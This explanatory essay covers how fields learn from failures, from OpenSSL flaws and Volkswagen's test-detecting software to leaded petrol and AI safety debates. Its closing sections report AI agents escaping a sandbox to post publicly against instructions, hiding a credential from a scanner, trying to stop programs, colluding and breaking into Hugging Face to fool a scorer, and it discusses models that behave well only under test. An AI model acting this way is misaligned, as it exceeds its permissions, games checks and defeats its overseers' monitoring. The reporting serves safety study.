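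The number of known flaws in a program depends heavily on how hard people look for them. In 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which many websites use to encrypt connections. Heartbleed let attackers read passwords and keys from a website's memory. OpenSSL's developers then started looking properly for flaws, which made the program's record look much worse than before. By the end of 2016 they had found and fixed 91 flaws, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020).

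Later work mostly supports the view that patching improves old code. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time*, followed OpenBSD to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure, although today's developers did not necessarily write safer new code. But XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* found no common trend across a large set of projects, with security bugs rising in some and falling in others.

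### When AI does the searching

AI has made it much easier to search for flaws. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organizers had planted in real programs, and repaired 43. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a computer remotely. The flaw was already in the code when Ozment and Schechter counted OpenBSD's known flaws.

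These results weaken Rescorla's argument, which depends on attackers being unlikely to find the same flaw. In 2026 an OpenAI tool independently identified vulnerable code matching four of six flaws that developers later fixed in dnsmasq, a small program found in many home routers. One program is weak evidence, but if people with similar AI models tend to find the same flaws, keeping a flaw secret does little to protect users.

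Faster patching also changes the calculation. Many phones and browsers now install updates automatically, as Rescorla hoped they would. If that cuts the cost of public attacks in the example from $4 million to $1 million, publishing is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 50 percent. Systems that update slowly, such as old routers and hospital equipment, remain in danger because an attacker can compare the patched program with the old one to find the flaw, and AI speeds up that work too.

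### Removing a whole class of flaw

Defenders can guard against a whole class of flaws at once instead of finding each one. In older languages such as C, a programmer who reserves space for 100 characters has to make sure that nobody can write 200. If the programmer forgets, an attacker may be able to overwrite the neighbouring memory and take control of the computer. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all such overwrites, either by refusing to build the program or by stopping it before the overwrite happens, so even a clever attacker has few to exploit.

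Google has used these languages for much of the new code in its Android phone software. Memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to under 20 percent in 2025, even though Google left most of the old code in place. This drop is the strongest evidence that defenders can get ahead of attackers, and it came from changing how programmers write software rather than from patching it faster.

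Other kinds of flaw remain even in a memory-safe language like Rust, where the British bank's mistake with PINs would have been just as serious. Memory errors have made up roughly 70 percent of security flaws at Microsoft, but Collicutt's rough count in *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs* put their share in OpenBSD at less than half of that.

Some flaws will remain, but Gaynor argues in *The worst truism in information security* that defenders still succeed when an attack costs more than it earns. For example, they can run a browser inside a sandbox, so that an attacker needs a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer. This works well against thieves, who have to make a profit, but less well against a government that will spend millions to read one person's messages.

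### The cars that recognised the test

The makers of a product can also behave like adversaries, if they want it to pass a safety test more than they want it to be safe. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars. Diesel engines produce a lot of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and cutting these emissions can reduce fuel economy or performance. American regulators measured the emissions by running a car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds.

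From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only while they lasted. Contag, Li and colleagues later analysed the code in *How They Did It*. The code compared the distance the car had covered over time with the profile of the official test, which was public and always the same. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

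Official emissions checks did not catch Volkswagen's defeat devices. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that manufacturers tested cars already in use and reported the results, and the EPA tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. Testing ten thousand cars that way would not have helped, because the defeat devices would have made every one pass.

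The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, had heard that European diesels were much dirtier on the road than in the laboratory, so it hired engineers at West Virginia University to check American models. The engineers put portable measuring equipment on three cars and drove them on Californian motorways, city streets and mountain roads (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

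On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. In a California regulator's laboratory, the same two cars emitted about half the limit or less. The gap was especially odd because the road tests began with warm engines, which normally pollute less than the cold engine at the start of the laboratory test. A third car mostly met the limit on the road, except on hilly routes.

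Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers or accuse anyone, and they warned against generalizing from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that the two high-emitting cars were Volkswagens. The third was a BMW, and Yacobucci took its lower emissions as a sign that Volkswagen could have met the standard honestly.

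Volkswagen first told regulators that the cars had a software problem that a voluntary recall would fix. It did not admit to cheating until September 2015. About 590,000 cars in the United States had the cheating software, and reportedly 11 million worldwide. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

A week after accusing Volkswagen of using software to cheat emissions tests, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests designed to catch such software. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reported that the agency would no longer rely only on the standard laboratory test. An EPA official said the agency would not tell manufacturers what the extra tests were. European officials were already drafting road tests before the scandal, according to ICCT (2014), and made them compulsory for new models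 from 2017.

Regulators could have acted much earlier. The EPA had accused Volkswagen and Chrysler of using such "defeat devices" in 1973, and seven makers of heavy engines in 1998. Volkswagen was an extreme case of a common problem. British, French and German officials road-tested almost 150 diesel models after the scandal, and about 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to the University of Michigan. Most of those manufacturers did not hide what their software did, and claimed that legal exemptions allowed it.

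### When nobody means to cheat

A thief who attacks a bank doesn't corrupt the bank's own tests, so the bank's engineers can trust their results within the limits of what they tested. Volkswagen corrupted its emissions tests, but people inside the company knew the truth, and investigators could question them and read the code. Misleading results are harder to correct when a system has been optimised to score well on its own evaluation, because the developers may be fooled too.

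An honest car maker could reproduce Volkswagen's emissions cheat without anyone intending it. Suppose the company has a computer try 10,000 settings for an engine and keep those that pass the laboratory emissions test and use the least fuel on the road. Some of the settings happen to relax the pollution controls whenever the steering wheel turns. These settings pass the test because nobody steers a car on the laboratory's rollers, and they save fuel on the road, so the computer ranks them first.

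Machine-learning developers run a similar risk when they train a system to score well on a test and then use the same test to judge whether the system is safe. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, which may be the behaviour the developers wanted or something that only looks like it under test conditions.

Repairing the failures a test finds can make the remaining ones harder to detect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 versions of a system have a dangerous fault, and a test catches 90 of them. The developers retrain those 90 until they pass. If retraining removes the fault in half of them and hides it from the test in the other half, 55 dangerous versions remain, counting the 10 that the test missed at first. Nearly halving the number of dangerous versions is worth doing, but every version now passes the test, so running it again will not find any of the 55.

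A corroded hinge pin slips whether or not an engineer is watching, so the ladder company could learn about the fault from complaints. An AI system that behaves well whenever it is under test would damage the failure-learning loop at the observe step, because its developers would have no failures or near misses to study. They also couldn't tell whether a fix worked, since a falling failure count could mean fewer faults or better-hidden ones. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth makes a related argument about problems that stay hidden from the people trying to fix them. An AI system can also act as an outside attacker, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked into Hugging Face.

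The methods that exposed Volkswagen suggest remedies such as measuring behaviour in real use, letting outsiders design the tests, and inspecting the system itself instead of relying on its results. UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* quotes researcher Kirill Levchenko as saying that laboratory testing is "just not enough anymore". His team could find the cheat because engineers had written it as code that a person could read. A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers that nobody wrote, so it is much harder to inspect.

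Developers can also keep some tests out of training. But if they adjust the system until it passes one of these tests, they have optimised it for that test too, and they need a new one.

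## Which conditions let learning from failures work?

Airlines learned quickly from their failures, but owners of old buildings learned slowly. Regulators who relied on laboratory tests missed Volkswagen's cheating for years. Scholars of risk have argued since the 1970s about when learning from failures works. Some think trial and error nearly always works better than trying to foresee every harm, while others think certain systems will keep having accidents however much people learn.

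### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was a leading defender of trial and error. In *Trial Without Error*, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that nobody try a technology without a guarantee against harm. "Without error there is no learning", he wrote. He argued that first models are rarely reliable and that people remove the bugs as they gain experience, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. Such a demand, he wrote, would have ruled out the steam engine. He was probably right, though boilers killed thousands of people before engineers learned to control them.

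Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety* compares two strategies, anticipation and resilience. *Anticipation Versus Resilience* defines anticipation as predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, for example by banning a drug that might be harmful. It defines resilience as the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear, for example by having an industry that can develop drugs for new diseases.

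*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) explains that Wildavsky's argument for resilience starts from uncertainty. Nobody can foresee everything a new technology will do, and the same technology usually brings both safety and harm, so banning it also gives up benefits that nobody has discovered yet. Wildavsky also thought that a system stays safe as a whole only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. For example, if a government rescues every large company in trouble, people never learn which methods don't work.

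He did prefer anticipation when people can predict what will go wrong and know what to do about it. Locked exits in a crowded theatre meet both tests. If either is missing, he thought, prevention may do more harm than good. He also wanted people to sample the unknown "in small doses". In his 1979 letter he accepted guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous harms, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry. A country with several sources of energy can cope if one turns out badly.

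Short mainly objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who suffers from other people's errors. He also objected that Wildavsky credited experience with discoveries that came from science and from government health monitoring, which is itself a kind of anticipation. Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety*, was more sympathetic. He thought prevention worked well for familiar technologies with limited consequences, and that preparing for emergencies might work better for unfamiliar ones. But if an unfamiliar technology could cause a catastrophe, prevention is hard because nobody understands the technology, and recovery may be impossible.

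Two other political scientists, Morone and Woodhouse (1988), argued in *Averting Catastrophe* that trial and error works badly when a trial exposes very large areas, when the harm is irreversible or slow to appear, or when there are too many possible hazards to watch, as with the more than 60,000 chemicals American industry then used. Yet they found that the United States had so far avoided catastrophe from nuclear power, toxic chemicals and genetic engineering. Regulators had limited the damage an accident could do, assumed the worst in some cases, tested in advance and set priorities, instead of simply waiting for errors. Morone and Woodhouse allowed that the country might also have been lucky, or that some of the harm might not have appeared yet.

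### Accidents that learning cannot remove

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a much gloomier lesson from Three Mile Island. His *Accidents, Normal* summarizes the theory he published in 1984, that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not expect and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A nuclear plant has both features. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dam is tightly coupled but simple.

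Four failures combined at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half of the reactor's core melted.

Experience helps so little with such accidents because each one reveals only one of the dangerous combinations of failures. A plant with 1,000 parts that can fail has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 41 billion possible groups of four, though nearly all are harmless. Adding a safety device adds another part that can fail. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed for safety in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some dangerous systems, shrink them or redesign them completely.

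He conceded that accidents of this kind are rare and that preventable failures of single components are far more common. He attributed the Challenger, Chernobyl and Bhopal disasters to large, avoidable mistakes. He also acknowledged that commercial flying had become about as safe as anything risky can be, though he still expected the growth of air travel to bring a catastrophic accident every month. That forecast was too pessimistic, since scheduled flights now average less than one fatal accident of any size a month.

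Researchers at Berkeley replied by studying organizations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including air traffic control and two American aircraft carriers. These "high-reliability organizations" made safety a priority, kept backups, let people on the spot make decisions, and learned from near misses as well as accidents. The Berkeley group also rejected Wildavsky's preference for trial and error, because a single error in some of these organizations could destroy an industry.

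*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) weakens this reply by pointing out that these systems were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Controllers keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes, and a carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. The Berkeley researchers themselves wrote that the people they studied had "nearly full knowledge" of the technology. Space Shuttle staff had nothing like that knowledge. Of the Shuttle's just over 4,000 most critical components, more than 3,000 flew with waivers for problems that engineers had not fully resolved.

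But Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered only one remedy, adding backups. Engineers can instead remove parts, separate them or use less dangerous materials. They can also limit the damage from an accident without predicting its cause, just as a lifeboat is useful whatever sinks the ship. Perrow's own examples seem to support this. He noted that jet engines are simpler than piston engines, and that narrower routes and separation rules loosened the coupling in air traffic control. Learning from failures can therefore work even in the systems Perrow worried about, if people are willing to change a system's structure as well as repair the part that broke.

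Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that before most disasters people knew about the hazard and did not act, as with the rubber seals that destroyed Challenger. They reject the idea that disasters come from interactions nobody could foresee. The Washington collision and the MD-11 bearing fit their account. But the bearing reports arrived among thousands of others, so the hazard was harder to recognize then than it seems now.

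### Seven conditions

The histories of boilers, buildings, bridges, aircraft, cars and software suggest seven conditions that help people learn from failures:

- Failures are survivable, so people remain able to correct them.
- Somebody notices the failures, or at least the near misses.
- Investigators can trace a failure to something that people can change.
- The design is stable enough for the lesson to apply to the next copy.
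- Lessons arrive before the technology has spread too far.
- Somebody has both the power and the motive to act.
- The environment does not adapt to defeat the fix.

The condition about speed is easy to underestimate. Suppose a product has 1,000 users, the number doubles every year, and its harm takes ten years to appear. When the first 1,000 users fall ill, about a million people are already using it. Even if sales stop that day, most of the harm is still to come. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says that managing a technology takes both knowledge of its risks and the capacity to control it, and that circumstances that favour one tend to work against the other. For example, when a technology is new, few people depend on it and it is easy to change, but nobody knows much about the harm it does.

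The first table covers the failures themselves. Some of the verdicts are debatable, especially where a field changed over time.

| Field | Survivable? | Visible? | Traceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Yes: one boat or building at a time | Partly: few people studied non-fatal explosions | Late: false theories lasted for decades |
| Buildings in earthquakes | Yes: one region at a time | Rarely: strong earthquakes are decades apart | Yes: from ruins and laboratory tests |
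| Bridges | Yes: one bridge at a time | Partly: collapses are obvious, small cracks are not | Mostly: experts still dispute the Tay |
| Airliners | Yes: one or two aircraft at a time | Yes: recorders and near-miss reports | Yes: wreckage and identical aircraft |
| Cars | Yes: few deaths per crash | Yes: police record millions of crashes | Partly: rare defects look like driver error |
| Ordinary software | Usually: but one update can stop millions of computers | Partly: rare faults stay hidden for years | Usually: engineers can read the code |
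| Self-driving fleets | Yes: few people per crash | Mostly: cars record what they sense | Partly: nobody can read the trained values |
| Software security | So far: mostly theft and disruption | Partly: intruders hide | Usually: once someone finds the flaw |

The second covers the circumstances in which people have to use the lesson.

| Field | Stable design? | Lessons in time? | Power and motive? | Environment that doesn't adapt? |
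|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | On rivers: less so on land | No: thousands were in use first | Late: insurers, then state codes | Yes: rust has no strategy |
| Buildings in earthquakes | Partly: steel joints changed after testing | No: builders repeat a flaw for decades | Mainly for new buildings | Yes: but the next earthquake may be stronger |
| Bridges | Partly: spans keep growing | Mostly: new types start with few copies | Partly: nobody made Maryland assess the Key Bridge | Yes: though ships grow |
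| Airliners | Mostly: the 737 MAX was an exception | Mostly: fleets take years to build up | Mostly: regulators can ground aircraft | Yes: except for hijackers and bombers |
| Cars | Mostly: models change gradually | Partly: old cars stay in use | Since 1966: but owners ignore recalls | Mostly: drivers use up some of the safety |
| Ordinary software | No: small changes break distant parts | Often: but updates also spread faults fast | Usually: the maker can send a fix | Mostly: but use changes |
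| Self-driving fleets | No: retraining can change anything | So far: fleets are still small | Yes: one operator controls every car | Mostly: but roads and traffic change |
| Software security | No: new code brings new flaws | Often not: attackers can strike before users patch | Partly: many users never patch | No: attackers look for another way in |

Airliners come closest to meeting every condition and have one of the best safety records. Eight fields are too few to prove that the conditions caused the success, so it helps to look at cases where learning went badly.

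### Fifty years of leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel burns unevenly. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The next year, five workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery died after violent delirium, and dozens more fell ill. New York City and several other places banned the fuel, and its maker, the Ethyl Corporation, suspended sales in 1925.

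Deaths among workers who made leaded petrol were easy to see and trace, and the industry made its factories safer. The danger to the public was much harder to observe. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before the public and the government noticed. A government committee, which had only a few months, examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, and found no grounds for a ban. It warned that wider use might have different effects and urged the government to keep studying them, but for the next four decades scientists paid by the industry did most of the research.

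The best known of them, Robert Kehoe, argued that the body naturally contained some lead and could get rid of small amounts. His comparison groups seemed to support him because they had lead in their bodies too. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that this lead was not natural, estimating that Americans carried about a hundred times as much as people had before industry. Kehoe had been comparing highly exposed people with people who were only somewhat less exposed.

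In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman measured the lead in children's baby teeth and found that those with the most lead scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than those with the least. No doctor could notice such a loss in one child. But if scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, lowering every child's score by five points more than doubles the share below 70, from 2.3 to 4.8 percent.

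By then the United States was already cutting back, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars generally had from the 1975 model year to reduce other pollutants. The EPA had also ordered a gradual reduction to protect health. Ethyl sued, but in 1976, after half a century of trial and error, a federal court ruled that the agency could act on a serious risk in anticipation of harm, without waiting for proof that harm had occurred.

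The benefit of using less leaded petrol then became measurable. Average blood lead among Americans fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. Partly because of this result, the EPA tightened its limits on lead in petrol, which it had considered loosening. By 1988–1991 average blood lead was 78 percent below its level in the late 1970s, though food canners had also stopped using lead solder. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person.

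Leaded petrol met some of the conditions well. The additive hardly changed for decades, and society survived the harm. But people lacked a visible failure, an unexposed group to compare with, and a powerful organization that wanted to find out. Morone and Woodhouse note that persuasive evidence about the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and that evidence about lead and asbestos took even longer.

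Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons, gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, before anyone could see the damage, two chemists worked out from theory that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most uses of them in spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

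### Thalidomide

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug caused severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, in more than 10,000 children. Because these malformations were otherwise so rare, doctors could trace them to a single drug. But the harm didn't appear until months after the mother took thalidomide, and by the time the company withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961, it had been sold in dozens of countries.

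The United States had not approved thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, turned down the American distributor's application in November 1960 because the evidence of safety was inadequate. Early in 1961 she learned of reports of nerve damage, which gave her another reason to keep asking for better evidence. She had not foreseen that the drug would cause malformations in babies when she first refused, but her demand for evidence protected most American families from them. In 1962 Congress strengthened the rules for testing new drugs.

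### When the first try has to work

NASA's Parker Solar Probe, launched in 2018, had to work inside the Sun's outer atmosphere, where no spacecraft had been before and no one could repair it. The physicist Steven Byrnes worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built a package of sensors and electronics for the probe. His essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes how such teams work.

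Engineers begin by writing down exactly what the device must do and what heat, vibration and radiation it will meet. For example, a sensor might have to send a measurement every few milliseconds, with an error no larger than a stated limit. The engineers then build a model that predicts the performance of the whole device from the properties of its parts, including what happens if a part fails. The model shows where they need backups or a larger safety margin.

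Next they test the parts, and then larger assemblies, in vacuum chambers, ovens and centrifuges. The engineers want many measurements to compare with the model, because a component that survives but runs ten degrees hotter than predicted is a sign that they have misunderstood something. Such a result is like a near miss in the laboratory.

At its closest, the probe passed 3.8 million miles above the Sun's surface, where sunlight is about 475 times as intense as near Earth. A carbon heat shield kept most of the instruments near room temperature. One particle detector had to stick out past the shield, so engineers tested it in a vacuum chamber by heating it with modified IMAX projectors and firing charged particles at it. A radio signal takes about eight minutes to travel between the Sun and Earth, so the probe also had to protect itself. If sensors near the edge of the shield's shadow detected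 sunlight, the onboard computer would turn the spacecraft back into the shade.

Even on this mission, engineers could check their predictions before the hardest passes. The first close pass, in November 2018, was about 3.6 times as far from the Sun's centre as the closest one six years later. The intensity of sunlight falls with the square of the distance, so it was about 13 times weaker on the first pass. Gradual steps like these help only if the danger also grows gradually. As Byrnes observes, someone who fears that a large nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere learns little by first setting off a smaller one.

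Careful engineers also fail on the first try. In June 1996 Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute into its first flight. Its guidance software came from the slower Ariane 4 and could not store one of the larger numbers that the new rocket's speed produced. The backup unit ran the same software and had already failed the same way. Engineers could have found the fault on the ground by simulating the new flight path with the real equipment, but they did not.

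Engineers who must get a design right the first time therefore rely on deliberate tests and well-established theory instead of failures in service. The Parker Solar Probe team could draw on decades of spacecraft failures and knew how carbon behaves when it gets hot. The boilermakers of 1820 had neither accurate theory nor good tests, so they could not have calculated a safe boiler however careful they were.

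### What famous successes can prove

Three of the seven conditions help but are not strictly necessary, because some field has become safer without each one. Ordinary software improves even though its design keeps changing, California's buildings became safer even though lessons arrived decades late, and Google reduced memory errors in Android even though attackers kept adapting.

Learning from failures in service seems to require that the failure is survivable and visible, that its cause can be traced, and that someone is able and willing to act. The reason is mainly logical, since people can't correct a failure if it leaves no one able to respond, if nobody notices it, or if nobody can identify its cause. But investigators only need to trace the harm back to something people can change. For example, doctors stopped thalidomide long before biologists discovered how it damaged the embryo.

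The conditions also affect one another. Learning slowly is tolerable when each failure does limited harm, as with a badly designed stair. But if a fault that could do irreversible damage reaches everyone before anyone notices it, learning slowly may make the failure unsurvivable.

We cannot use history to test the need for survivable failures in the same way, because a technology that destroyed the society using it would leave no one to write its history. The other comparisons also suffer from selection bias, because people who cite aircraft and bridges choose them for having become safe. Perrow describes the opposite mistake in accident investigations, where investigators blame conditions A and B for an explosion at a plant, but nobody checks the plants that had A and B and never exploded. Similarly, even if every safe industry had good investigators, we would still need to know whether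 the industries that stayed dangerous had them too.

Passenger airships filled with hydrogen are one such case. Their crashes were visible, society could survive them, and officials investigated them. But airlines abandoned the airships after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937 instead of making them safe. A good safety record can also be partly luck. After the Bhopal leak killed thousands of people in India in 1984, the American government counted 17 releases in the United States over about 20 years that could have been as deadly. According to Perrow, those releases lacked the other circumstances that made Bhopal so lethal.

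A fairer sample would include technologies regardless of how they turned out, such as everything that went on sale in the 1920s. That would cover early airliners, but also leaded petrol and the radium tonics people drank for their health.

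## How far does the precedent carry over to AI?

AI developers already learn from some of their failures, and LeCun and OpenAI expect this method to keep working as systems become more capable. Some people who know engineering practice well doubt it, and their objections concern what engineers need before the method can work.

### Can anyone write the specification?

Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in 2021 that AI safety would "get there" if developers adopted the practices common in other engineering fields. He called the wholesale rejection of those practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that smart people had ever made. In 2022 he explained that he had in mind hundreds of pages setting out how an AI system should behave in each kind of use and how much error was acceptable.

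Steven Byrnes quotes both remarks in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* and disagrees. His former colleagues, who built sensors for the Parker Solar Probe, knew exactly what the sensors had to measure. But suppose a company wants an AI that can do what Jeff Bezos did and build an enormous business by itself. In 1994 nobody could have written a specification for running a cloud computing company, because Bezos and his staff had not invented that business yet. Such an AI would be valuable because nobody would have to tell it in advance what to do.

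Byrnes argues against specifying only what an AI system must not do, such as break the law. A capable system that follows the letter of such a list will find loopholes, however long the list is. If developers could make the system follow the spirit of the list, they would need only one rule, "Don't do bad things." He thinks nobody knows how to build a system that reliably follows either the letter or the spirit.

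Byrnes still considers engineering practice relevant to AI. An AI that could permanently seize power would have to behave well the first time it got the chance, and he considers the methods behind the Parker probe the bare minimum for getting anything right the first time. He suspects that the specification would have to describe the system's motives instead of its actions, and says he doesn't know how to write or test such a specification. He also turns Achiam's complaint against OpenAI and its competitors, which in his view lack the ability, culture and time for such careful work.

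One commenter on the essay suggested a way around the missing specification, based on Nancy Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents. Engineers can specify the outcomes they must avoid and the conditions that make those outcomes possible, without describing everything the system should do. For example, if lightning would destroy a device, they keep it indoors during thunderstorms. This would solve part of the problem, because engineers can write down and check a requirement such as "An agent under test must not reach the internet." OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to meet that requirement in 2026. For failures like that, Achiam is right that AI companies should do what other engineers do.

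Another commenter wanted developers to make narrow parts of AI very reliable, for example by getting a model to resist a certain kind of attack 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes answered with an example of distribution shift, in which a car can be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. Engineers who have tested a car only on the track need to understand it well enough to predict how it will handle in the rain, but AI developers don't understand their models that well.

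### Problems that stay hidden

John Wentworth accepts that trial and error works in most fields. He expects that if it works for AI too, people will survive without special effort, because customers will complain about the faults they see and companies will want to fix them. He therefore thinks safety researchers should concentrate on cases where trial and error fails.

A sudden leap in ability is the best-known case where learning from failures might not work for AI, but Wentworth is more interested in ordinary cases. Suppose a software executive pays programmers whenever the number of error messages on her dashboard falls. They fix some faults, but they also delete some of the messages because that is easy, so the program fails silently and the customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks developers make the same mistake when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers, a common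 method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training rewards any answer the raters approve of, including answers with errors they can't see.

People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly. Its owner shares the plans online before anyone thinks to ask whether the generator would be easy to turn into a bomb.

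A commenter objected that Wentworth treats iteration as something that either works or fails. The commenter argued that training on ratings fixes some problems and hides others, so it may be good enough if the task is moderately hard, and in that case more research on it could determine whether it works. Wentworth replied that such in-between cases are rare and that he thinks relying on iteration will almost certainly fail for AGI. His examples show that iteration can fail in ways people overlook, but they don't justify that much confidence.

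How far the precedent carries over may depend on how many attempts developers get. If AI abilities leapt suddenly, developers would have no chance to learn from failures. Even with gradual progress, the problem would change between attempts. Suppose a model has 100 dangerous faults, and in each generation developers remove half of the existing faults while the new model's abilities add ten. The count would fall to 60, then 40, 30 and 25, and level off near 20. If each new model changed less and added only five faults, the count would level off near 10. Iteration greatly reduces the number of faults in both cases, and smaller steps reduce it further. Whether 10 or 20 faults are tolerable depends on how much harm each one can do.

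A 2026 proposal to make AI development more open to iteration accepts Wentworth's claim that people will probably fail if they can't iterate, but argues that they can partly choose whether they can. Developers could take smaller steps between models, test new abilities where a failure would do limited harm, and look for safety methods that are more likely to carry over to the next model. Wildavsky similarly advised sampling the unknown in small doses. The proposal concedes that AI companies would first have to face much less competitive pressure, and doesn't explain how to reduce it.

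### One try or many?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers will get only one try at making an AI safe once it is strong enough to overpower people. Engineers can safely study an AI only while it is weaker than that, but their methods must keep working after it becomes strong enough. If the methods failed then, nobody would be left to improve them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can reach to repair.

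The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a review that this argument depends heavily on a large, sudden jump in ability. If AI improves in smaller steps, developers can study systems only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one and use them to help with safety research.

Byrnes thinks the speed of AI progress matters less than where it leads. He expects even gradual improvement to end with millions of systems that think faster than people, learn continually and could reorganize the world if they chose to, and no safe test resembles that situation.

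MacAskill is right that small steps make each prediction easier, since the last model is a better guide to the next one than to a superintelligence. But small steps help little with a danger that can't be detected until it is too late. Much therefore depends on whether dangerous behaviour first appears in systems too weak to do great harm, as some of it did in 2026.

### A model that didn't give up

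OpenAI's handling of a model for long-running tasks is a good example of learning from a model's misbehaviour. OpenAI paused the model and later restored it to limited internal use. In one case, staff had it work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to the workplace chat program Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which called for a public post. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the result. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already copied the technique. In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognize it.

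OpenAI found that the model retained its instructions less well during long tasks, and trained it to do better. It also found that its safety checks assessed each action separately, so a series of permitted actions could add up to something nobody would have allowed. A new monitor examines the whole series and can pause the work. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. One miss was an attempt to stop every program the model had permission to stop, which failed only because the command timed out.

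By 20 July, after several weeks of restored use, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. A few weeks is a short time to look for rare failures, and OpenAI didn't publish how many cases the monitor caught or missed.

Older models stopped when they met a barrier, so gaps in the sandbox did little harm. The new model kept trying, which made those gaps dangerous, much as MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX made a faulty angle-of-attack sensor dangerous.

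### The break-in at Hugging Face

The day after OpenAI published this account, it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The attack began with a test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks they could not complete. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. The agents looked for ways to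 fool the automatic scorer instead, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized this as outside their task.

Another commenter on Byrnes's essay hoped that developers could build a reliable system out of many unreliable AIs. This works well only if the AIs fail independently, and copies of a model are no more independent than the MD-11's two lugs. During the main part of the attack, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in. About 95 percent of the agents in the incident were copies of a single model.

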